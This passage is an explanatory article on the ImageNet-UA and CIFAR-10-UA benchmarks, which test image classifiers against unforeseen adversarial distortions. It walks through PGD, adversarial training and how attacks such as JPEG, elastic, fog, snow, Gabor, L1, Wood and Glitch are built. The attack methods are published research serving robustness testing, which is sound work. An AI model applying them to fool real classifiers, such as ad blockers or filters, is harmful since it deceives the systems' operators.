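# Benchmark suites of unforeseen adversarial distortions for image classifiers

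## What is an unforeseen attack, and why test against one?

ImageNet-UA and CIFAR-10-UA are test suites for image classifiers, which are programs that label what a picture shows. The suites measure how often a classifier still returns the right label after an attacker has distorted the picture in a way its developers did not train it to withstand. The distortions include warping the picture, adding imitation fog or snow, and altering the picture in its JPEG-encoded form. Kang, Sun and colleagues set out the method in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), and later versions of the paper named the suites and then rebuilt them. ImageNet is a large public collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller one with ten classes of very small images.

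### Adversarial examples

Most image classifiers are neural networks. Their developers train them by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the network labels its training pictures correctly. A trained network can label new pictures very accurately and still fail on pictures that someone has tampered with. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by calculating what would raise the network's error the most. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different pictures.

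An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels one picture "Panda" but mislabels a second picture that a person can't tell apart from the first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". An adversarial tester therefore looks for the most harmful distortion within some limit and records how the classifier does against it, whereas an ordinary test with random noise measures how the classifier does on average.

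### Measuring the size of a change

Setting a limit requires a number for how much a picture has changed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual format for ImageNet networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives a list of changes. An Lp norm reduces that list to one number by raising the size of each change to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. L1 is therefore the sum of the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. L∞, the limiting case as p grows, is the size of the largest change.

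Suppose an attacker changes four values by +3, −4, 0 and 0. The L1 norm of this change is 3 + 4 = 7, the L2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the L∞ norm is 4. Another attacker adds 2 to all four values, which gives an L1 norm of 8, an L2 norm of 4 and an L∞ norm of 2. The second change is larger by L1 but smaller by L2 and L∞. A cap on L∞ lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while a cap on L1 allows drastic changes to a few pixels.

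An Lp attack changes pixel values while keeping one of these norms under a limit, called the distortion size and written ε (epsilon). *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI's web announcement of the first version of the paper, shows an L∞ attack that changes each colour value in a photograph of a black swan by at most 32. A person can still recognise the bird, but a standard network confidently mislabels it.

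Values of ε are not comparable across attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of the suites, uses ε values up to 32 for L∞, 4,800 for L2 and 612,000 for L1. For its elastic attack, which warps the image, ε goes up to only 16 because it limits displacements rather than colours. Some papers also rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, and write an L∞ limit of 8 as 8/255.

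### How an attacker finds the worst distortion

With 150,528 values to adjust, blind trial and error is slow. An attacker who can look inside the network has a better guide in the gradient, a list that gives, for every value in the picture, how much the network's error would grow if that value rose a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard procedure, starts from a random point within the limit and then repeats two moves: a small step that increases the error, and a return to the allowed set if the step has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round, for an L∞ limit, in this form:

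x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t rounds, L is the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, α is the length of a step, and Π moves the picture back into the allowed set. If the limit is 8 and a step raises a colour value to 11 above its original, Π lowers it to 8 above. In the transfer study, Kang and colleagues ran 50 rounds per picture when they tested a network against the L∞ attack.

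An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the network's internals, while one with black-box access can only submit pictures and see the labels returned. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, along with one about the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the network gives any label other than "cat". In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "dog", and uses PGD to lower the loss on that label. The transfer study used targeted attacks, with the target drawn at random from the wrong classes.

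### Adversarial training

The best-known defence turns the attack into training material. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its true label, δ for a change to the picture, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part is the attack, which finds the change in S that most worsens the network's prediction. The outer part trains the network in the ordinary way on the changed pictures.

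In practice, attacking and training alternate. For each batch of training pictures, Kang and colleagues picked a random wrong class as the target for each picture and attacked the current network, at a distortion size drawn at random between zero and a maximum. They then updated the network on the attacked pictures alone before moving to the next batch. Each picture needed ten rounds of PGD (thirty for the elastic attack) before the network could train on it, so adversarial training takes many times more computation than normal training.

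Because of that expense, much of the work behind the suites uses ImageNet-100. The usual ImageNet benchmark has a thousand classes, and ImageNet-100 keeps every tenth one, sorted by identifier in WordNet, the database of English words from which ImageNet takes its categories. The pictures stay at 224 by 224 pixels, a resolution that Kang and colleagues believed the elastic and JPEG attacks need.

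### Why the training attack is a poor test

Any robustness a network gains from adversarial training is relative to S, the set of allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that it reached similar losses. They concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any other gradient-based attack. This conclusion applies to different ways of searching one set, which in their experiments was defined by an L∞ limit. It doesn't cover changes outside that set, some of which are trivial to a person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by a single pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most pictures, a large one in every Lp norm. Mądry and colleagues named broader notions of visual similarity as an important direction for research.

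Most evaluations test a network only against attacks the defender anticipated. For example, a team trains a network against an L∞ attack, then reports its accuracy under an L∞ attack. Kang and colleagues think this practice gives "optimistic robustness assessments". They object that real attackers need not keep to small Lp changes and do not announce their method in advance.

The first objection comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who found that well over fifty defence papers assume the same kind of attacker, one who receives a random picture from the dataset and may add a change whose Lp norm stays under ε. To see whether any real attacker is limited in this way, they sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted must make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original. Others need only preserve the content, or produce something that looks unsuspicious, and the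 least restricted may submit anything. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter need only preserve the content, because willing viewers will put up with cropping, a large border or a film of a television screen. The defence literature's favourite example is a stop sign with tiny alterations that mislead a self-driving car, but a vandal doesn't need to keep the changes small and can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes and found no compelling example. Their criticism concerns security, and they accept that there are other reasons to study small changes.

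Four months later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) described a candidate in *AdVersarial*. Some ad blockers recognise advertisements by how they look on the screen, and they built attacks on seven visual classifiers of this type. They argue that the small-change rules fit this case perfectly, because an advertiser wants to get one specific advertisement past the blocker without the user noticing anything.

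Kang and colleagues use ad blocking as their main example of an unforeseen attack. They write that online advertisers defeat ad blockers with perturbed pixels, and that the blockers are trained only on the previous generation of ads. This claim goes further than their source, in which Tramèr and colleagues made the perturbed ads themselves. The arms race they observed in the wild was over web page code. For example, Facebook kept scrambling the code behind its "Sponsored" caption so that blockers would not find it. The example is therefore weak evidence that real attackers use distortions outside the Lp limits.

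It answers the second objection better. An ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so an ad network can download it, study it and prepare an attack at leisure. Tramèr and colleagues expect that retraining the blocker on the latest adversarial ads would do little to protect it against new perturbations, and producing a new attack takes far less work than retraining. Their attack on one of their seven targets also shows, on a small scale, what an unforeseen attack can do. The blocker Ad-Highlighter recognised a standard advertising logo by average hashing, which shrinks an image and records which pixels are brighter than the mean. This method is designed so that small Lp changes barely affect the result. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time by adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo, which did not change how the logo looked on the page.

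### The definition and the rules of the test

Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that leaves the picture's true label unchanged, as judged by a person. Without the second condition, the test would be meaningless, because an attacker could defeat every classifier by painting the whole picture black.

The first condition makes "unforeseen" a relation between an attack and a defence. L1 attacks are well known, but they count as unforeseen for a network whose developers trained it only against L∞ attacks. None of the attacks in the suites is secret, because their code is public. Developers agree to act as if they didn't know the attacks, so "held-out attack" is the more literal name. The 2020 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) advises developers not to train on the six test attacks, though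 they are welcome to train on others. The 2023 version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, makes not training on the test attacks a condition of the test, and supplies eleven further attacks that developers may use to tune a defence.

The defender does not know the attack in advance, but the attacker has full white-box access to the classifier, and the defence must let the attacker compute gradients. Some earlier defences had looked strong only because they masked their gradients, which deprived PGD of the information it needs without removing the underlying weakness. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be less robust than originally reported. The attacker computes distortions against the classifier only after the developer has finished it, so the suites consist of attack programs rather than a fixed collection of distorted images.

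Kaufmann and colleagues write the quantity that they want to measure as

average over (x, y) and A of [ min over x′ in S(A, x) of 1{f(x′) = y} ]

where A is a type of attack, S(A, x) is the set of pictures that A can make out of x within its distortion size, and f is the classifier. The last term equals 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 if it does not. The minimum means that a picture counts as a success only if no permitted distortion of it leads to an error. Any wrong label will do for the attacker, so this definition is untargeted. The difference from the standard measure lies in the average over A, which replaces a single Lp attack with a population of different ones.

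The attackers in these suites most closely resemble the one Gilmer and colleagues describe who must preserve an image's content, and at large distortion sizes the changes are easy to see. As in the Lp tests, the attacker starts from a given picture and alters it digitally, so neither kind of test covers an attack such as putting a bag over a stop sign.

### From the transfer study to the 2023 suite

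| Date | Work | Made by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Transfer study | Kang and colleagues (OpenAI, Stanford, Columbia, UC Berkeley) | 32, of 5 types |
| August 2019 | 2019 study, the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* | The same five authors; OpenAI announced it on 22 August | 4 new ones, plus existing types |
| June 2020 | 2020 suite, the second version, which introduced the names ImageNet-UA and CIFAR-10-UA | Kang and colleagues, again the same five | 8, of which 6 held out |
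| 2023 | 2023 suite, the rebuilt version | Kaufmann and colleagues, eleven authors, four of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit | 19, of which 8 form the core test |

The transfer study's 32 attacks in the last column are five types (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) at six or seven sizes each, with each size counted as a separate attack. The four new attacks in the 2019 study are JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor (which covers the picture with a computed texture), although a form of the JPEG attack had already appeared in May. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that other researchers start with L1, elastic, fog and a variant of JPEG. In the 2020 suite, a developer may know about the L∞ and L2 attacks, and the other six make up the test. Kaufmann and colleagues call eighteen of their nineteen attacks new, including those first published in 2019.

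The dataset also changed. The 2020 suite uses ImageNet-100, while the 2023 suite evaluates models on ImageNet and uses a hundred-class subset for some of the more compute-intensive training methods. All three versions of the paper are titled *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, so readers need to know which version a score comes from to interpret it.

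## How do the JPEG, elastic, fog, snow and Gabor attacks work?

An Lp attacker decides separately how much to change each colour value in a picture. Most of the attacks in the suites take a detour. A small rendering program distorts the picture, the program has adjustable settings, and the attacker looks for the settings that do the most damage. For fog, the settings control how thick the fog is in different places. For the elastic attack, they control how far each part of the picture moves. Kaufmann and colleagues write all the attacks of the 2023 suite in one form:

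x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, δ is the list of settings (or latent variables), A is the rendering program and x_adv is the distorted picture. The norm is L2 for some attacks and L∞ for others. An ordinary L∞ attack also fits this form, with A(x, δ) = x + δ.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts (δ) | What the program does with it | Norm on δ in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
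| JPEG | The coefficients of the JPEG-encoded picture | Decodes them into pixels | L∞ |
| Elastic | An arrow for each pixel | Smooths the arrows and shifts the picture along them | L2 |
| Fog | Offsets in a procedure that draws cloud patterns | Lays the resulting fog over the picture | L∞ |
| Snow | The brightness of individual flakes | Filters the flakes and lays them over the picture | L2 |
| Gabor | The values of scattered points | Turns each point into a small patch of stripes | L∞ |

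### Getting a gradient for the settings

Projected gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to each setting. The network's own gradient stops at the pixels, so the attacker has to carry it one stage further back with the chain rule:

∂L/∂δk = sum over i of (∂L/∂x′i) · (∂x′i/∂δk)

Suppose raising one fog setting slightly would brighten fifty pixels. The first factor is how much the loss would change if pixel i became brighter, and the second is how much brighter the setting makes that pixel. Multiplying the two for each pixel and adding the fifty products gives the gradient for the setting. PGD then runs as usual, except that it updates δ instead of the picture and projects δ back onto the allowed set. On ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues run 80 iterations for JPEG and fog and 100 for elastic, snow and Gabor.

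All this requires A to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a setting produces a proportionally tiny, calculable change in the picture. Ordinary software for drawing fog or compressing pictures often isn't differentiable because it uses random numbers and rounds its results. Kaufmann and colleagues took the idea for their fog, snow and JPEG attacks from an existing collection of non-adversarial corruptions, but had to change how the programs generate the effects to make them differentiable.

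A randomised search that tried 1,000 settings for each image left accuracy at 74.1%, averaged over the core attacks, while PGD, which uses the gradient, reduced it to 7.2%. Harmful fog patterns are evidently rare among those the program can generate, so an attacker who guesses will seldom find one.

(Their formula for the best δ has a wrinkle. It asks for the smallest loss on the true label, which would help the classifier. Either the sign is a slip or L stands for the attacker's own loss, since the attacks plainly do lower accuracy.)

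In an attack of the form A(x, δ), the limit ε applies to the settings δ, so it fixes the exact set of possible pictures but not how much a given picture changes. Warping a photograph of a clear blue sky by five pixels alters almost nothing, while the same warp changes many colour values in a photograph of a zebra.

### JPEG

JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding detail people hardly notice. An encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, usually shrinks the colour channels, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. The discrete cosine transform then converts each block into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. One coefficient holds the block's average level, and the others represent patterns ranging from slow waves to fine checkerboards. The encoder then quantises the coefficients by dividing each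 one by a number from a table and rounding the result to a whole number. The divisors are larger for the fine patterns, so those lose the most precision.

In the transfer study, Kang and colleagues put the limit on this encoded version of the picture:

‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

In the JPEG attack, the attacker runs PGD on the image's JPEG coefficients, z = JPEG(x′), and then decodes z into pixels. No coefficient may move by more than ε. Kang and colleagues call the decoder a right inverse, meaning it returns a picture whose encoding is z. A full inverse doesn't exist because many slightly different pictures share one encoding.

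What does a change to one coefficient look like? Take a single brightness block, leave out quantisation, and use the orthonormal version of the transform, which is scaled so that it preserves L2 norms. Adding 8 to the coefficient of the slowest horizontal wave changes the pixel in column c, counted from 0 to 7, by

8 · √(1/8) · √(2/8) · cos((2c + 1)π/16)

From left to right, the pixels in each row of the block change by +1.39, +1.18, +0.79, +0.28, −0.28, −0.79, −1.18 and −1.39 grey levels, so the left side becomes slightly lighter and the right side slightly darker. The L2 norm of the change is 8, the same as for the coefficient, but the L∞ norm is only about 1.4.

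An attacker who may change all 64 coefficients of a block by up to 8 can choose the signs so that the 64 waves add up at one pixel and move it by nearly 56 grey levels. The attacker can't move every pixel this far at once, because the root-mean-square change over the block can't exceed 8. A JPEG limit therefore allows some sharp local changes as well as broad smooth ones, and no single L∞ limit on pixels describes the same set of images.

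The distortion sizes for JPEG look tiny by comparison, stopping at 2 in the 2020 suite, but ε very probably counts quantisation steps, each of which can be worth many grey levels. If ε counted raw coefficients, a limit of 2 would hold the root-mean-square change in each channel to two grey levels. An L∞ attack that changes every colour value by up to 2 left a suitably trained network with 82.1% accuracy, whereas the JPEG attack at size 2 left even the most robust of the networks that Kang and colleagues trained on it with only 1.1%.

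Rounding is the awkward part for the gradient. A rounded number stays put when its input changes slightly, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD would have nothing to follow. The attacker avoids much of this difficulty by working on z directly, since the gradient then has to pass only through the decoder, which multiplies and adds. Where an attack does keep the rounding, it needs a smooth replacement. For this, Kaufmann and colleagues use ideas from a 2017 workshop paper by Richard Shin and Dawn Song on adversarial images that survive JPEG compression. A well-known replacement of this kind is

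round(z) + (z − round(z))³

which turns 2.4 into 2.064 instead of exactly 2. The result stays close to the rounded value, but it now rises a little when z rises.

Kang and colleagues also released two variants of the attack, L1-JPEG and L2-JPEG, which place an L1 or L2 limit on the same coefficients. They left L1-JPEG out of their full analysis because the two variants behaved so similarly.

### Elastic

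The elastic attack moves the contents of a picture around, as if someone had printed it on rubber and pulled at it in many places. It assigns each pixel an arrow, and the pixel takes on the colour found at the arrow's tip:

x′ = Flow(x, V), where x′(i, j) is the value of x at the point (i, j) + V(i, j)

The tip of the arrow usually falls between pixels, so Flow uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Suppose the upper two pixels have values 100 and 120, the lower two have values 140 and 160, and the arrow ends 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down. The interpolated value is 100 + 0.3 · 20 + 0.6 · 40 = 130. Moving the tip slightly to the right raises this value by 20 per pixel, and moving it down raises it by 40 per pixel. These rates are the derivatives that PGD needs. If the tip could move only in whole pixels, the value would jump from 100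 to 120 and provide no useful gradient.

The attacker optimises a field of arrows, W, and the program blurs it to get V. Without the blur, neighbouring pixels could swap places and the picture would turn into noise. In the transfer study, the blur is a Gaussian kernel of 25 by 25 pixels with a standard deviation of 3. Each arrow in V is a weighted average of the surrounding arrows in W, with most of the weight on those within a few pixels. The limit applies before the blur, so neither the horizontal nor the vertical part of any arrow in W may exceed ε.

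Assuming that the kernel's weights add up to one, the blur limits how V can distort the picture. If every component of W is randomly +ε or −ε, the arrows mostly cancel, and the typical component of V is less than a tenth of ε. To move part of a picture by close to the full ε, the attacker must line up the arrows over a patch a dozen or so pixels wide. Each component of V can differ by at most about 0.27ε between neighbouring pixels, so for ε below roughly 3.7, neighbouring pixels in a row can't sample the picture in reverse order, and the distortion only stretches and squeezes it. The transfer study used values of ε up to 16, at which the picture can fold over itself.

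The elastic attack can cause sharp changes in pixel values even when the arrows that displace the pixels vary smoothly. When an edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the colour values along the edge change abruptly and those on either side stay the same. This probably explains why Kaufmann and colleagues found that elastic distortions contain a lot of high-frequency noise (changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next), even though they look like a gentle wobble.

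The elastic attack descends from one that Chaowei Xiao and colleagues published in 2018. *Spatially transformed adversarial examples* also gave each pixel an arrow and used bilinear interpolation, but it kept the arrows smooth by adding a penalty to the attacker's objective for differences between neighbours. The penalty discourages rough warps but doesn't forbid them, and how far the picture moves depends on the penalty's weight and on where the optimiser stops. The elastic attack instead uses a blur and a hard limit, which determine in advance exactly which warps are allowed. Kaufmann and colleagues say they added the blur because ImageNet pictures have a higher resolution. Elastic is the only one of the attacks that they don't count as new.

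Kang and colleagues trusted the optimisation of the elastic attack least. In the transfer study, they ran it for two to three times as many rounds as the other attacks and still were not sure that PGD had found the worst warp. If it missed it, the accuracies they measured against elastic are somewhat too high.

The limit on W in the 2023 suite is unclear. One version of the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues still caps each component of W at ε, as in 2019, but the settings published with another version use an L2 norm of 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. An L2 norm of 0.25 pixels over the whole field would barely move the image, so the code must either apply the norm differently or measure the vectors in larger units.

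### Fog

Film and game makers have long needed clouds and mist that look irregular at every scale. A standard recipe is the diamond-square algorithm, which Fournier, Fussell and Carpenter described in 1982. It fills a square grid with numbers, from coarse to fine:

1. Give each of the four corners a value.
2. Set the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset.
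4. Treat the four smaller squares in the same way, with smaller offsets, and go on until every point has a value.

Suppose the corners are 0.2 and 0.4 at the top and 0.6 and 0.8 at the bottom. Their average is 0.5, and an offset of 0.1 makes the centre 0.6. The midpoint of the top side has three neighbours, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its value is their average, 0.4, plus its own offset. When the grid is full, each number sets the thickness of the fog at one point.

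In the fog attack, the attacker chooses the offsets that a random number generator would normally supply. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as "adversarially optimizing parameters in the diamond-square algorithm". The method suits PGD very well because every value in the grid is a sum of averages and offsets. If the attacker raises the offset of the centre by 0.3 in the example, the centre rises by 0.3 and the midpoint of the top side by 0.1. All the points that the algorithm fills in later rise by amounts that are just as easy to calculate.

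The order of the steps also gives the attacker control at several scales. An early offset shifts a whole bank of fog, while one from the last round affects a single point. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs a grid of 257 by 257, the next size up that the algorithm can repeatedly halve down to single points. The grid has about 66,000 offsets, less than half the number of colour values in the picture. Fog is also grey, so the attacker can hide or lighten parts of the picture but can't tint them. In the standard recipe, the offsets shrink each round, which keeps the fog soft because neighbouring points depend on mostly the same earlier offsets.

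In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues moved fog from the main test to the extra attacks, so it no longer counts towards the main score.

### Snow

The snow attack begins with a grid that is almost entirely zero. Each non-zero cell is a snowflake, and its value is the flake's intensity. The program then passes a filter over the grid to spread each flake over several pixels. A filter shaped like a short line turns the flakes into streaks, like those falling snow leaves in a photograph. The program adds the streaks to the picture, and Kaufmann and colleagues optimise the values of the non-zero cells.

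The filter is a convolution, which multiplies and adds, so the gradient is again simple. If the filter spreads a flake over three pixels with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a flake of intensity 50 brightens them by 10, 30 and 10. To find out whether a brighter flake would help the attack, the attacker sums the network's gradient values at those three pixels, using the same weights.

Leaving the empty cells empty keeps the distortion recognisable as snow. If the attacker could fill every cell, the streaks would merge and could form almost any blurry pattern. But this also means that the attacker can't move the flakes. PGD can only brighten the more useful ones, such as a flake on a dog's eye, and fade the less useful ones, such as a flake on the grass behind it.

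The L2 limit lets the attacker choose between giving many flakes small values and giving a few flakes large ones. The middle distortion size in 2023 is 15, so the squares of the flakes' values may add up to 225. This allows 225 flakes with a value of 1, nine with a value of 5, or one with a value of 15. An L∞ limit would cap every flake at the same value, so lowering the values of unhelpful flakes would not allow higher values for the others.

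### Gabor

A Gabor kernel is a small patch of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edge. In one common form its value at a point (u, v), measured from the centre, is

g(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2π(u cos ω + v sin ω) / λ)

The cosine produces the stripes, where λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next and ω is their direction. The exponential makes the stripes fade away from the center, and σ sets how quickly. With λ = 8 and σ = 4, the bright stripe in the center has a value of 1, the dark stripes four pixels to either side reach −0.61, and the next bright stripes reach only 0.14, so about three stripes are clearly visible.

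Scattering many such patches over a picture produces Gabor noise. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, define it as the convolution of a Gabor kernel with sparse white noise. This means setting a few random points in an empty grid to random values, then replacing each point with a copy of the kernel multiplied by that point's value. Overlapping copies reinforce or cancel each other, and the result can look like wood grain, woven cloth or ripples on water, depending on the kernel.

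Co and colleagues drew Gabor noise at random to test how sensitive networks are to it. They point out that image networks learn filters that resemble Gabor kernels, so this noise should trigger strong responses. Their noise does not depend on the picture or on the network's gradient. For the attack in the suites, Kaufmann and colleagues instead optimise the noise by running PGD on the sparse grid to which the program applies the kernels. The attacker can therefore set the strength of each patch of stripes, and can swap its light and dark stripes by choosing a negative value.

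The Gabor attack is similar to the snow attack in that it scatters values on a grid, convolves them with a kernel and overlays the result on the image. Because the kernels differ, a snowflake only brightens a small area, while a Gabor patch brightens and darkens alternating parts of a wider one. Kaufmann and colleagues bound the Gabor grid with an L∞ norm, so no patch can exceed a fixed strength, and weakening some patches does not allow others to be stronger.

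### The same names on different scales

Fog, snow and Gabor have the same names in every version of the suites, but their numerical settings have changed greatly. In the code that Kang and colleagues released for the earlier versions, the distortion sizes range from 128 to 8,192 for fog, 6.25 to 1,600 for Gabor, and 0.0625 to 8 for snow. The 2023 settings range from 0.3 to 0.7 for fog, 0.02 to 0.06 for Gabor, and 10 to 25 for snow.

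The limits for fog and Gabor have shrunk by factors of hundreds or thousands while the limit for snow has grown, so rescaling colour values from 0–255 to 0–1 can't explain all three changes. Kaufmann and colleagues must have changed how the settings affect the image, how the limit measures those settings, or both. They also searched for the step sizes that made each attack most effective. The 2023 fog attack at 0.5 is therefore not just a much weaker version of the earlier one at 128.

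### L1 and the Frank-Wolfe method

One held-out attack in the 2020 suite, the L1 attack, changes the pixels directly. At its largest distortion size, 612,000, it can move 2,400 of the image's 150,528 colour values across their entire range.

PGD is a poor fit for this attack because it has to project the picture back into the allowed set. This is trivial for an L∞ limit, since one can trim each value separately. An L1 limit restricts the total change across all values, and each value must also remain a valid colour. Correcting for one requirement and then the other doesn't generally give the nearest allowed picture, because trimming a value that is brighter than white leaves room under the L1 limit that other values could use. Kang and colleagues call this projection "a complicated operation" and avoid it with a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956.

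The Frank-Wolfe method never leaves the allowed set, so it has no need of a way back. In each round, it pretends that the current gradient holds everywhere and asks which allowed picture would then be the worst. The answer is easy to compute. Every unit of change costs the same, so the attacker spends the budget on the colour values with the largest gradients and pushes each as far as it can go. In outline, with colours between 0 and 1 and a budget of ρ:

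```
start from a random allowed picture
for t = 1 to T:
    g = gradient of the attacker's objective at the current picture
    target = original picture
    go through the colour values, largest |g| first:
        push the value in target to 1 if g > 0, or to 0 if g < 0
        stop when the total change reaches ρ (cut the last push short)
    current = (1 − 1/t) · current + (1/t) · target
```

For example, suppose a picture has only four values, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, with a budget of 1 and a gradient of 3, −1, −4 and 0.5. The third value has the largest gradient in magnitude, and it is negative, so the attacker lowers that value from 0.5 to 0, which uses 0.5 of the budget. The first value has the next largest gradient, and it is positive. Raising that value to 1 would require 0.8, but only 0.5 is left, so the attacker raises it to 0.7. The target picture is 0.7, 0.9, 0 and 0.6.

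The last line of the loop mixes the target with the current picture. With weights of 1/t, the result after T rounds is the average of all T targets. Each target is an allowed picture, so their average is allowed too, because averaging can't push a colour out of its range or raise the total change above the largest total among the targets. The early targets are based on gradients that are soon out of date, but their weight falls with each round. Kang and colleagues consider the method more principled than the optimisation in earlier L1 attacks such as EAD, which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues had published the year before.

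The changes appear as scattered, strongly coloured specks. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the L1 attack from the test and built the suite entirely from attacks that put no Lp limit on the pixels.

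## Which attacks did the 2023 suite add?

Five of the nineteen attacks in the 2023 suite (JPEG, elastic, fog, snow and Gabor) have counterparts in the earlier versions. The other fourteen are new, but they also use PGD to adjust the settings of a program that distorts the image. Kaufmann and colleagues published the code for all nineteen in a repository named adversarial-corruptions.

### Eight attacks for the score, eleven for practice

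Only the eight core attacks count towards the main score: Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them because they differ from one another and work against both small and large networks, and limited them to eight so that tests would run quickly. Developers can use the other eleven to make choices such as how strong the attacks in adversarial training should be, or run them afterwards as a fuller test.

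This resembles the usual machine learning practice of choosing settings on one set of data and reporting results on another. The separation is not very strict, because several of the extra attacks closely resemble core ones. Klotski displaces parts of the picture, as Elastic does. Polkadot scatters coloured shapes over it, as Kaleidoscope does, and Blur removes fine detail, as Pixel does. A developer who tunes a defence on all eleven extra attacks, which the rules allow, is therefore partly preparing it for the core test.

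Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the core attacks, although the suite's rules exclude this. Their paper, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studies a developer who learns of new attacks one at a time and retrains the classifier after each. They used all eight core attacks at the medium distortion sizes and added L2, L∞, a warping attack and a recolouring attack. Because they both trained and tested on the core attacks, their accuracies are not comparable with scores on the suite.

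### Wood

The Wood attack darkens a picture in concentric rings, like those on a sawn tree trunk. The rings come from a formula that depends on a pixel's distance from the centre:

F = sin(√(X² + Y²))^β

X and Y are the pixel's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and β is a fixed exponent. Left alone, the formula would draw the same perfect circles on every picture. The attacker bends them in four steps, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out as follows:

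1. The attacker keeps a coarse grid of arrows and holds them within the limit ε.
2. The program enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation until every pixel has an arrow.
3. It shifts each pixel's coordinates by the arrow and puts the shifted coordinates into F.
4. It multiplies the picture by the result.

Suppose β is 2, so that F lies between 0 and 1. At a distance of 11 from the centre, F is almost exactly 1, and the pixel keeps its colour. If the arrow makes the program evaluate F at a distance of 12.5 instead, F drops to 0.004, and a pixel with a brightness of 200 turns almost black. F changes smoothly between these two distances, so PGD has a gradient to follow.

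Wood and Elastic both use a field of displacement vectors, but Elastic moves the image, while Wood moves a pattern of rings laid over it. The vectors come from a coarse grid, so neighbouring pixels have similar ones and the rings bend without breaking up. F has one value per pixel, shared by all three colour channels, so the attacker can darken a dog's ear but can't turn it green.

The published limits seem too small if the formula measures distance in pixels. The medium limit is 0.05, and a shift of a twentieth of a pixel would hardly move a ring. The code probably uses a larger unit. If that unit were the width of the picture, 0.05 would be about eleven pixels. The rings are probably also broader than the formula alone implies, since Kaufmann and colleagues found that the changes Wood makes are concentrated in low frequencies, meaning they vary slowly across the picture.

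### Glitch

Glitch imitates the coloured fuzziness of a damaged image file. The program greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the red, green and blue layers independently within each bar. The attacker chooses the shifts. An earlier 2023 version of the paper describes the bars and the shifts but not the greying.

The colours appear where the layers no longer line up. For example, a white pole five pixels wide, in columns 10 to 14 of a black background, has full red, green and blue in every pixel. If the attacker moves the red layer three pixels to the right, columns 10 to 12 keep only green and blue and turn cyan, columns 13 and 14 stay white, and columns 15 to 17 turn red. A plain grey wall would look the same after any shift, so the damage is greatest where the picture has edges and fine detail.

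Glitch gives the attacker few settings. With one shift for each colour layer in each bar, a picture cut into twenty bars would have sixty, compared with 150,528 colour values for an ordinary L∞ attack. Even so, Glitch images are the hardest for people to recognise among the core attacks. The three limits on ImageNet are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, so the strongest version allows little more than twice the shift of the weakest.

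### Kaleidoscope

The Kaleidoscope attack overlays randomly coloured polygons on the image. The attacker then adjusts the single colour that fills each polygon and the brightness of each pixel along its border, with the same L∞ limit on both adjustments.

The attacker can set the border pixels one by one but can only change a polygon's fill as a whole. One number sets the amount of red across the polygon, so if the polygon covers 900 pixels, the gradient for that number is a sum over all 900, and many of the terms may cancel out. The attacker can use the border pixels to draw a fine pattern of light and dark, but only along thin lines.

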